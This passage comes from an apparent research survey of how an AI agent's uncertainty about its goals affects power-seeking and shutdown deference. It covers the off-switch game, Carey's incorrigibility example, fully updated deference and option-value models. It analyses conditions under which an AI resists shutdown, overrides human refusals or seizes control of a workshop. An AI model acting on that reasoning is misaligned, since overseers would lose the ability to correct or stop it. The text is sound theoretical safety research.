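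If the agent instead has a hundred equally likely goals that it will never tell apart, it must rate each outcome by the mean of a hundred rewards, in which high and low rewards mostly offset each other. A single uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 0.289, while the mean of a hundred draws has a tenth of that, about 0.029. The best of ten such means is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so being able to choose gains the agent only about 0.04. If getting that choice lowers the reward by 0.1 under every goal, the agent with one goal will still take it, but the agent with a hundred will not.

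The gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidate goals, so with about twenty candidates it is no longer worth the 0.1 the agent gives up to get it. Having more outcomes to choose from raises the gain surprisingly little. The agent with a hundred candidate goals would need more than two thousand outcomes to gain 0.1.

These figures depend heavily on the rewards being independent. An agent's candidate goals are likely to resemble one another, since the same evidence made each plausible. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 post, makes this point about an AI system that infers several possible goals from the same human behaviour. Suppose that half of each reward comes from a component that all the candidates share. An agent with one known goal then gains about 0.31 from choosing, an agent with a hundred candidate goals still gains about 0.2, and both give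 up the 0.1.

Even if the candidate goals have no use of power in common, an agent that averages over them may still find power worth seeking. If there are n equally likely goals, and each gains only from its own separate use of power, averaging divides the value of power by n. To a system that knows its goal, control of the workshop is worth 2.25 times as much as settling, so the system would settle if it had three candidate goals but not if it had two. If control were worth a thousand times as much as settling, the system would settle only if it had more than a thousand candidates.

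A discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* considers an AI system with equal credence in maximizing paperclips and in maximizing staples. Such a system has no reason to turn half the universe into each. It might look for an object that counts as both, but if that object takes too much material, it will do better to gamble on whichever of the two is more efficient to produce. Its doubt halves the value it expects from the universe, but half a universe of paperclips is still far more than it could make without seizing anything. Doubt reduces what an agent would give up to gain power, but whether this is enough to deter it from seeking power depends on the goals.

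In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a model in which doubt changes how an agent uses resources without making it want them less. The agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and each variable rises with the square root of what the agent spends on it. People care about five variables that the agent knows. They also care about a hundred of the others, but the agent does not know which. An agent that considers only the five known variables spends 200 on each. One that also averages over the possible sets of a hundred spreads part of its budget among the rest. Armstrong then changes the objective to the lowest of the variables people care about, and the agent hedges much more widely. All these agents spend the whole budget. Because of the square roots, doubling the budget would raise the expected score by about 41% in each version,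 so doubt does not make extra resources less useful in proportion to the score the agent already expects.

### Goals that cancel

Opposite goals, such as wanting more paperclips and wanting fewer, cancel completely only if the agent has equal credence in them. If it has credence p in wanting more and 1 − p in wanting fewer, each extra paperclip is worth 2p − 1 times what it would be worth to an agent certain that it wanted more. At p = 0.55, that is a tenth. The agent still makes paperclips, but it would give up only a tenth as much to get the means to do so. At p = 0.45, the value is minus a tenth, so the agent works to get rid of paperclips, and it might want resources for that too.

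Armstrong ends his post by asking about a variable that people might want either high or low, when the agent does not know which. If the two possibilities are equally likely and equally important, averaging removes the variable from the decision but does nothing to protect it. An agent that is indifferent to the temperature of a room will let it go to any extreme if that helps with something else. The agent has a reason to leave the temperature alone only if moving it the wrong way does more harm than moving it the right way does good. If the right direction is worth 1 and the wrong direction is worth −3, moving it either way is worth −1 on average, while leaving it alone is worth 0.

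Turner and colleagues show that if an agent is so ignorant of its goal that its credences treat the reward of every state alike and independently, the average reward function gives every state the same reward. In their model, all that matters then is the POWER of the state the agent is in when it learns its goal. If it will never learn its goal, every policy is equally good.

In the example of the rooms, the right-hand room has more POWER than shutdown when rewards are independent and uniform. But suppose the agent's credences about its own goal match this distribution and will never improve. It then expects a reward of 1/2 per step whether it is shut down or enters the right-hand room. Because it can't tell which of the room's two states is better, it can't use the room's additional POWER.

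An indifferent agent has no reason to seek power or avoid it, so a very small bias can decide which it does. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses a robot that may be rewarded for time spent on a square to its left or on one to its right. A summary posted under the piece compares this to a gambling machine with several arms, whose payouts the player never sees. To maximize expected value, the player should always pull the arm most likely to pay. If the squares are equally distant and the robot's credences are 0.5 and 0.5, it has no reason to prefer either square. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, it should go to the likelier square and stay there, even though the expected advantage is tiny.

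The same holds for shutdown. If the average favours staying on by 0.001, the agent stays on when doing so carries no penalty, but lets people switch it off when resisting carries a penalty of 0.002. A nearly flat average therefore makes an agent easy to influence. A small deliberate penalty on acquiring resources could be enough to restrain it, but an accident of training that made one candidate goal slightly more likely could be enough to make it seek power.

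### Acting on a wrong model of one's goal

*Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest*, a 2026 post, argues informally that an agent should be wary of maximizing at all while it may be wrong about what it wants. Its example is a person who spends years in law school because they think of themselves as someone who wants to be a lawyer, then finds that they hate practising law. Someone with inconsistent preferences wastes some effort and occasionally works against themselves, but someone who maximizes an almost-right utility function overrides their real preferences whenever the two conflict, and does more damage the more capable they are.

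The post applies this to an AI system that could leave humanity alone and take the rest of the universe. It likens a strict maximizer, which might wipe humanity out to get the universe a year sooner, to a law student who never goes to parties because they do not bring the degree any closer. The post advises AI systems to distrust reasoning that begins with "as a rational agent, I should..." and ends in acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

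The argument is aimed at an agent that treats its model of itself as certain. Armstrong answers worries of this kind by proposing that the agent include its uncertainty in what it maximizes. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies that an average of several not-quite-right goals is just another not-quite-right goal. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. The post adds that the true goal may get no consideration unless it has more than half the weight, because some plan may satisfy all the other candidates so well that the average favours sacrificing the true goal. This worst case is less likely if the candidates agree on most things, or if some losses are catastrophic under the true goal.

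The workshop example shows that the law-school argument depends on mistakes doing little harm or being easy to undo. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.8 in goal A. If a wrong product is worthless, acquiring control and making A is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the system does so despite its doubt. If instead making A does harm worth −2 under either of the other goals, the expected value falls to 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.36, and the system chooses the option worth 0.4. If it could notice the harm and undo it easily, the −2 would shrink toward zero and acquiring control would again be the better option.

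The argument therefore assumes that errors are seriously harmful and hard to reverse. Disempowering humanity is plausibly such an error. Saving money or keeping a spare copy of oneself usually isn't, so the argument gives an agent much less reason to avoid these modest forms of power. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid a takeover only if the agent has some credence in a goal by which a takeover is bad. If humanity's fate is unimportant under every candidate goal, doubt about which goal is right gives the agent no reason to spare humanity.

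In a footnote on irreversibility, the post goes further and calls expected utility maximization a heuristic for agents that make many decisions and can recover from mistakes, one that does not apply to exceptionally high stakes. That is a fair criticism of maximizing the expected amount of something, such as money, since an agent that accepts every double-or-nothing bet will almost certainly end up with nothing. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the post cites, also covers a single irreversible choice. An agent whose utility levels off as it gets richer can refuse the bet and still maximize expected utility.

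Averaging faces a more serious difficulty when the list of candidate goals is incomplete. Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* defends averaging over possible utility functions but accepts that the problem remains if those functions leave out important variables. An agent with a short list may also seek power too readily. If the workshop system overlooked goal C and split its credence equally between A and B, control would be worth 0.45 to it. It would take over, and if its real goal was C, it would get nothing.

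### Adding aversion to risk

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to make a robot cautious about rewards it was unsure of, and found that averaging over the possible rewards would not do this. Their robot encounters lava, which the designer of its reward function never considered. Since no lava appeared in training, the robot cannot tell whether the designer would have penalized it. The robot infers a distribution of reward functions that would have worked equally well in training. Maximizing expected reward over that distribution, they note, "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

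The robot therefore scores each route by its lowest reward across a sample of these reward functions, and takes the route with the highest score. It enters the lava much less often than a robot that takes the designer's reward literally, but the same rule makes it avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

The rule also needs a zero point for each reward function, and the choice of zero can change the plan. If the designers shift the rewards so that one option scores zero under every candidate, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. If they give the robot's starting position the same score under every candidate, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure.

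On the original numbers, settling scores 0.4 at worst, while acquiring control and making A scores 0 at worst, so the workshop system settles. But if the designers made acquiring control and making A the zero point, then under goal A, settling would score −0.5 and making B or C would score −0.9. The cautious rule would then have the system take control of the workshop and make A.

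## The view that an uncertain agent will defer to people

An agent that will never learn its goal can average its candidate goals and act as if the average were its known goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this stops working once a person can switch the agent off, because the person's decision may be evidence about the goal. They argue that an agent that treats the decision as evidence has a reason to keep its off switch working.

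Their robot's only goal is to maximize a particular person's expected utility, and it is unsure what that person's preferences are. Whether the argument carries over to an AI that is unsure about a goal of its own is a separate question. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies such set-ups as "assistance games".

### The off-switch game

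The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without consulting the person, which gives the person utility U. It can switch itself off, which gives the person 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it, which gives U, or switch the robot off, which gives 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

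A rational person approves the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Since the larger of the two is never below either of them, its average is at least the average of U and at least 0:

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

So the robot never expects to do worse by deferring, and it expects to do better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the action looks good on average, the gain from deferring is the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the average harm it would do if it were bad, because the person would prevent that harm.

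The inequality has the same form as the one for regret. Here, though, the person knows U and chooses after the robot makes its proposal, and so recovers the difference between the two sides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by receiving free evidence before a choice, since they can ignore it.

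Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Suppose instead that Rob is more confident that Alice would approve, and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain from asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, so Rob would do better to book if asking used up more than 0.5 worth of Alice's time and patience.

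The argument works only if the person's decision is related to U. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, then with the first range, deferring would be worth 5 on average and booking would be worth 10, so Rob would do better to book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike, which a robot has good reason to guard against because the strike carries no information about what the person wants.

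An agent that defers to people can also want power. Suppose the workshop system's three candidate goals are three possibilities for what people want, and it proposes to take control and make product A. People approve if they want A, and otherwise they leave the workshop under its present management. The proposal is worth (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.57, compared with 0.4 for settling without asking. With no one to ask, the uncertain system settled, but now it requests control and gets it a third of the time. The off-switch argument gives an AI a reason not to take power against people's wishes, but it doesn't give the AI a reason not to want power.

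In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't secure deference simply by making a robot as unsure as possible.

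### Mistaken refusals

People do not always know what is good for them, so a robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass anyone who might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. They think it would be reckless to let the toddler switch the car off. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

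Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Acting without asking is better than deferring when

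P(good) × P(refusal if good) × average benefit > P(bad) × P(refusal if bad) × average harm

The left side is what the robot expects to lose through mistaken refusals, and the right side is the harm it expects correct refusals to prevent. If the person never refuses a good action, the left side is zero and the robot has no reason to bypass them, no matter how many bad actions they approve. So only an overseer who refuses good actions can be worse, from the robot's point of view, than no overseer.

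Neth applies the same idea to Alice's answers, which may mislead Rob because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose that her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the confident Rob, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking, once ε is above about 1.2%. With the first range, where Rob is less confident, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so Alice's answer would have to be wrong about 31% of the time before Rob did better to book without asking. But a robot that is confident enough has a reason not to defer, however rarely people err.

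The example also shows that deferring is different from learning. Suppose that ε is 2% and that Rob may hear Alice's answer and then do as it likes. If she refuses, there is still a 16% chance that she would enjoy the hotel, because Rob was so confident beforehand. Booking against her refusal is worth about 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5, which is roughly 3, so Rob books whatever she says. Rob loses nothing by listening, as Good's theorem implies, but it doesn't benefit either, because her answer never changes what it does. If deferring means letting her answer decide whether to book, Rob prefers not to defer.

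One reply is that a helpful assistant ought to behave this way. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them and may disobey. They proved that the best such robot follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. It serves anyone else better by sometimes disobeying, and over time it comes to follow only the orders that are best. They write that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate about whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature or a bug.

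Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given its own beliefs and goals, and that this seems fine if its prior (its initial beliefs about Alice) is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If Rob defers only when its prior is suitable, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth also worries about higher stakes, such as a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. But an AI that recognizes how bad a mistake could be has a strong reason to ask before acting. If a bad outcome in the second hotel example had an average value of −100 instead of −5, with everything else the same, Rob would defer at any error rate below about 20%. The danger comes from an AI that underestimates the harm or is much too sure that it won't happen.

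### Doubts about learning

The comparison with free information also depends on how the AI learns and chooses. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its credences by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Neth argues that a real AI system may not meet either condition. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them will sometimes accept a loss to avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Agents without precise probabilities can also have reason to refuse free information.

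A developer could avoid these difficulties by building only expected utility maximizers. Neth thinks this would have a drawback, since many people care especially about bad outcomes and might want their assistants to do the same. It also would not remove the doubt about updating. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so an AI system will probably approximate it, and a sophisticated system would know that its updating might go wrong. If there is any chance of this, then in some possible situation the system maximizes expected utility by refusing information.

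This shows that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often an AI would refuse to defer. An AI that thinks it has a one in a million chance of misreading an answer will refuse only if the answer is worth almost nothing to it. Neth answers that a single refusal could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible, and that misleading signals, at least, are common in ordinary life. The second point is stronger because the hotel example needs an error rate of little more than 1%.

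### Private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks. Even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, the AI sometimes does better by acting without permission.

In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

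| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average value of running it is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is 2, so she approves. The pair gets 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, although the AI sometimes runs code that she would have stopped.

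Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Yet giving the person more information can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking. Her better information makes it worthwhile for the AI to signal the type of code by whether it asks, which works only if it does not ask every time.

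Limited communication can have the same perverse effect, but full communication from the AI removes the problem. If the AI in the first example tells the user which code it has, she can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. The AI then loses nothing by always waiting. This works well when the AI's information fits in a message, as it does here, but helps less when the AI's reasons for a proposal are too long or too technical for anyone to check in time.

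### A wrong model of what people want

So far the AI has judged its own uncertainty accurately. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal version of the assistance game.) In the paper's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's preferences that the AI doesn't know. The person knows the fact and can tell the AI what to do.

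There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into 54. With the error, the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1. Nothing the person says about the hidden fact can change the AI's choice, and an order to shut down has no effect either. In 5% of cases the AI has the error and the risky action is disastrous, which contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average result. The person can never gain more than 2, so the AI does more harm than good on average, whatever orders they give.

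The faulty AI is still uncertain and still learns from people. But both of the values it considers possible favour the risky action, so learning which is right does not change its decision.

Carey then adds a rule that forces the AI to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and stop the AI if it takes the risky one, which yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it will take that route. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too. If the reward exactly matches what the AI would lose by shutting down, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to change its choice. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, and for an AI that has no incentive to remove or evade it even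 if much of the rest of the system is faulty.

Milli and colleagues looked for ways to make a robot detect its own mistakes. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that only followed orders. They therefore recommend erring toward a model with too many features. They also tested a robot that obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If the model fails the check, the robot obeys from then on. This improved the results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were.

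Carey replies that the test relies on other parts of the system that may also be broken. Suppose the AI cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It will predict every order perfectly, pass its own test and then carry out the bad action each time. If the good action was to shut down, it will ignore every shutdown order. The test that Milli and colleagues devised is still useful because omitted features are a likely kind of error, but a robot can detect only the errors its designers thought to test for.

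### Fully updated deference

An AI that operates for a long time can learn about people in ways other than waiting to see whether they reach for its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this as an important limitation of their model. An AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, developed this point into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

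In the post's example, an AI is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the switch, which the AI takes as strong evidence against blue. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right, so a guess is worth 0.5 on a scale where making the right product is worth 1. Once the AI is off, people will pursue what they actually want. If the AI expects this to be worth more than 0.5 by the standard it is trying to satisfy, it lets them switch it off. With a million candidates instead of two, a guess is worth almost nothing, so the AI would defer even if it expected people's actions to satisfy that standard only slightly.

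But the AI can also resist the switch, find out which product is right and then make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that letting people switch it off is worth 0.6, and that resisting, learning and then acting is worth 0.9 after subtracting the harms of resisting. The AI then resists, because its doubt made shutdown better than guessing, but it can remove that doubt without being shut down. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself even before it has learned anything.

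Russell objects that no sensible designer would choose this AI's prior, which gives probability only to three kinds of office supplies. He adds that "keep observing" is itself an action, and unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, then by the off-switch argument it has a reason to propose observing and wait for an answer. The AI also need not learn human preferences perfectly. If acting on its final estimate gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than they could be unaided.

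Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He also believes that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on an average far from human values. Even a perfect rule would leave the original problem unsolved, because it would make correction unnecessary without making the AI accept it. If the designers had left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them add it later.

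According to the post, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. A defender of assistance games can use this to argue that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to them. Suppose the AI's prior includes what people really want and the AI interprets the evidence correctly. If it then concludes that people would be better off with it running, it is right, and shutting it down would be a mistake by their own standards. If the prior leaves out what people want, the fault is in the prior. This is the problem Carey raised, and it would affect almost any AI that had learned the wrong goal.

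This reply correctly identifies the source of the error, but it does not restore people's ability to switch the AI off. People want an off switch chiefly to protect against faults they have not found, and an AI with a faulty prior will resist shutdown once it expects to gain more from what it learns by staying on than it would lose by overruling them. Uncertainty makes an AI defer as long as people have information that it needs and cannot easily get without their cooperation. Some researchers are hopeful because they think AI systems will depend on people in this way for a long time, during which people can improve how the systems learn. Even so, uncertainty is a poor safeguard against some of the worst outcomes, because a capable AI is unlikely to doubt that people don't want to be killed.

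### Deference from other sources

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if people make mistakes, an AI will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. They add two requirements. First, people must be able to say that two options are incomparable, because someone forced to choose between such options may answer differently on different days and so appear irrational to the AI, which weakens its reason to defer. Second, an instruction to shut down must take priority over any amount of success at a task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on priority alone, without requiring uncertainty. His AI has five separate objectives, in descending order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch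 usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. He proves that in a one-round version of the game with private information, this AI always waits for permission, whatever each side knows and however often the person errs. Because the AI is rewarded for waiting itself, it would also wait for the toddler's permission. Its designers must still train it to have these objectives. Nayebi shows that small errors in learning them lead to only a small probability of failure in a single round, but this result does not cover an error as large as an undetected sign error like Carey's.

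## Whether the agent expects to learn its goal

An agent that expects to learn its goal can leave part of its plan open, so it does not have to serve the average of its candidate goals. In the workshop example, control is worth 0.9 to a system that learns its goal before it has to choose a product, and 0.3 to one that does not. If the system has a chance q of learning in time, acquiring control is worth

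0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Settling is worth 0.4 either way, because it leaves the system nothing to decide. The system therefore acquires control if q is above 1/6. Two systems with the same credences about their goals can make opposite choices if only one expects to find out more.

A chance of learning also limits how much extra candidate goals can reduce the value of power. With a thousand possible products instead of three, control would be worth almost nothing to a system that would never learn which one it wanted. But a 4/9 chance of learning (about 44%) would be enough to make control worth more than settling, however many products there were, because 4/9 × 0.9 is already 0.4.

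### Option value in economics

Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers a person who picks a set of options now and a single option from that set later. This person likes a restaurant that serves both fish and steak at least as much as one that serves only fish, and may strictly prefer it to both a fish-only restaurant and a steak-only one. That strict preference would be odd in someone who knew what they would want to eat, but it makes sense for someone who is unsure of their future tastes and rates each restaurant by adding up the value of the best dish it offers under each taste. POWER has the same form, since it averages the best an agent could do under each goal.

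Kreps's model does not determine which future tastes the person has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let the sets of options contain lotteries, which allows them to recover an essentially unique list of possible future preferences from the person's choices. They also allow for people who sometimes want fewer options, such as a dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts. An agent that expects to acquire goals it now rejects is like the dieter, and uncertainty about those goals gives it no reason to preserve the options they would favor.

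Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, applied similar reasoning to irreversible choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damming a valley brings a benefit of 1 now, and that its later effects are equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Someone who will never learn which value is correct expects 1 + 1 = 2 from building now and 1 from building later, so they build now. Someone who will learn this can wait and build only if the later effects are good. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they wait.

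The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5. Economists call this increase of 4 the quasi-option value, and the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) derives its size in a two-period model. If a project has a positive expected value, its quasi-option value is the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of the loss, here 0.5 × 8. The gain from deferring in the off-switch game has the same formula. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible project can still be the right choice. If the dam brought immediate benefits of more than 4, building at once would be better than waiting.

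People seem to follow this reasoning to some extent. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less now if they expect to learn more before a later choice.

### When waiting is better than acquiring

Arrow and Fisher used option value to argue for restraint, in their case leaving land undeveloped. Option value supports power-seeking in the workshop example only because settling is final there. Suppose instead that the system can leave the managers in charge, wait to see whether it learns its goal, and still have a 90% chance of taking control afterwards. If it learns nothing, it settles. Waiting is then worth 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which is more than acquiring control at once for any q below 1. If q is one half, waiting is worth 0.65 and acquiring control now is worth 0.6.

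Delay may make a takeover harder, for example if the managers improve their security. With q still at one half, the system does better to acquire at once only if waiting would reduce its chance of success below 80%. So an AI that expects to learn its goal has the most reason to seize power early when it thinks its opportunity is about to disappear. Otherwise it has a reason to wait, especially if the takeover would destroy something that one of its candidate goals might value.

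The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives with time or through separate research from information that only the project itself can produce. Scientists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing a forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When acting is the only way to get the information, the chance to learn strengthens the case for acting.

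Pan suggests that an AI system might have no time to work out its goal until it was well into a takeover attempt, which would put it in the oil company's position. If the workshop system could learn its goal only after taking control, waiting would be worth no more than the 0.4 from settling, and the system would again take control at any q above 1/6. Giving an AI system the time and means to examine its goals while people are still in charge would remove this particular reason for a takeover.

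Expecting to learn does not always make flexibility more attractive. Economists agree that this "irreversibility effect" holds for all-or-nothing choices, but disagree about choices of degree, such as how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect is more widespread than earlier work suggested and that the true exceptions are rather special. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision maker becomes more flexible.

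A small variation on the workshop shows how the condition can fail. Suppose that one unit of the right product satisfies each candidate goal completely, and that the system can buy machines for 0.2 each. Each machine can make one unit of any product. A system that will never learn its goal buys three machines and makes one unit of each product, while a system that will learn its goal before production starts needs only one machine. The value of learning falls from 2/3 with one machine to zero with three. So when goals are easy to satisfy fully, an agent that will never learn its goal can want more resources than one that expects to learn it.

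### A goal revealed at a random time

Turner and colleagues (2022) give a precise model of the value of learning for an agent that acts over many steps. In their "delayed specification assistance game", a person tells an assistant its true reward function at a random time t. The assistant cannot affect when the person speaks, and the person's actions do not change the environment.

The paper compares an agent that expects to learn its goal to a driver without a passenger and to an empty restaurant. The driver may wait within quick reach of many likely customers, and the restaurant's staff may prepare for many likely orders. They know that a request will probably come but don't yet know what it will be.

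Once the assistant knows its reward function, it should simply follow the best policy for it. The harder problem is what to do before then. Theorem 2.7 gives the expected value of any policy for the waiting period. Let R̄ be the average reward function, s₀, s₁ and so on the states the assistant visits, and γ the discount factor. The value, scaled by 1 − γ to keep it finite, is

(1 − γ) × E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + ... + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ, γ) ]

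where E averages over when the assistant learns and over any chance in the environment. The first term covers the steps up to and including the one at which the assistant learns, and the second covers everything after it.

The proof is short. Before time t, the assistant cannot tell its candidate goals apart, so only the average reward function matters. From time t on, it can follow the best policy for whichever goal is the true one, so its expected future value is the average of the optimal values. Writing V̄*(s, γ) for that average, the definition of POWER implies that

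V̄*(s, γ) = (γ / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s, γ) + R̄(s)

Substituting this into the total yields the theorem, which gives POWER a role in the agent's own reasoning. Thorstad describes POWER as the expected value of the optimal policy when rewards are uncertain. For an agent about to learn its rewards, POWER does measure this, apart from the scaling and the reward for the current state.

The distribution inside POWER is now the assistant's own credence, so a room with many exits need not score highly.

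### Indifference without learning, POWER with it

Proposition 2.8 covers the cases in which at least one of the two terms does not affect which policy is best. If every state has the same average reward, the assistant earns the same while waiting under any policy, so it should maximize the discounted POWER it expects to have when it learns its goal. The same is true when γ is 1, because an endless future then outweighs any rewards collected during a finite wait. If every state has the same POWER, the assistant should maximize its average reward while waiting. If both are the same everywhere, or if γ is 0, every policy is equally good.

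An agent whose credences about reward are independent and identical for every state is indifferent among all policies if it will never learn its goal, but cares only about POWER if it will. This is the sharpest form of the disagreement over whether uncertainty about its goal weakens an agent's incentive to seek power. The two sides can start with the same agent and credences but reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether it will learn its goal.

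In the example of the rooms, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the right-hand room has 2/3. Suppose the agent learns its goal on entering the room with probability q, and otherwise never learns it. Entering is then worth q/6 more per step than being shut down. Any positive q breaks the tie, but if q is small, the agent's preference for entering is weak, even when POWER is all it cares about. A penalty of 0.002 per step for avoiding shutdown would outweigh the gain unless q were above 1.2%.

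The chance of learning its goal can also change the decision of an agent whose average goal favours shutdown. In an earlier example, shutdown was worth 2 under both of an agent's goals, while state A was worth 3 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and state B was the reverse. If the agent will never learn which goal it has, it shuts down. But suppose it can stay on for a while without losing anything and still shut down later. If q is the chance that it learns its goal in that time, staying on is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, which is better than immediate shutdown for any q above zero. The workshop system needs a larger chance of learning, 1/6, because taking control is risky and it cannot go back to settling.

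### A constant chance of learning

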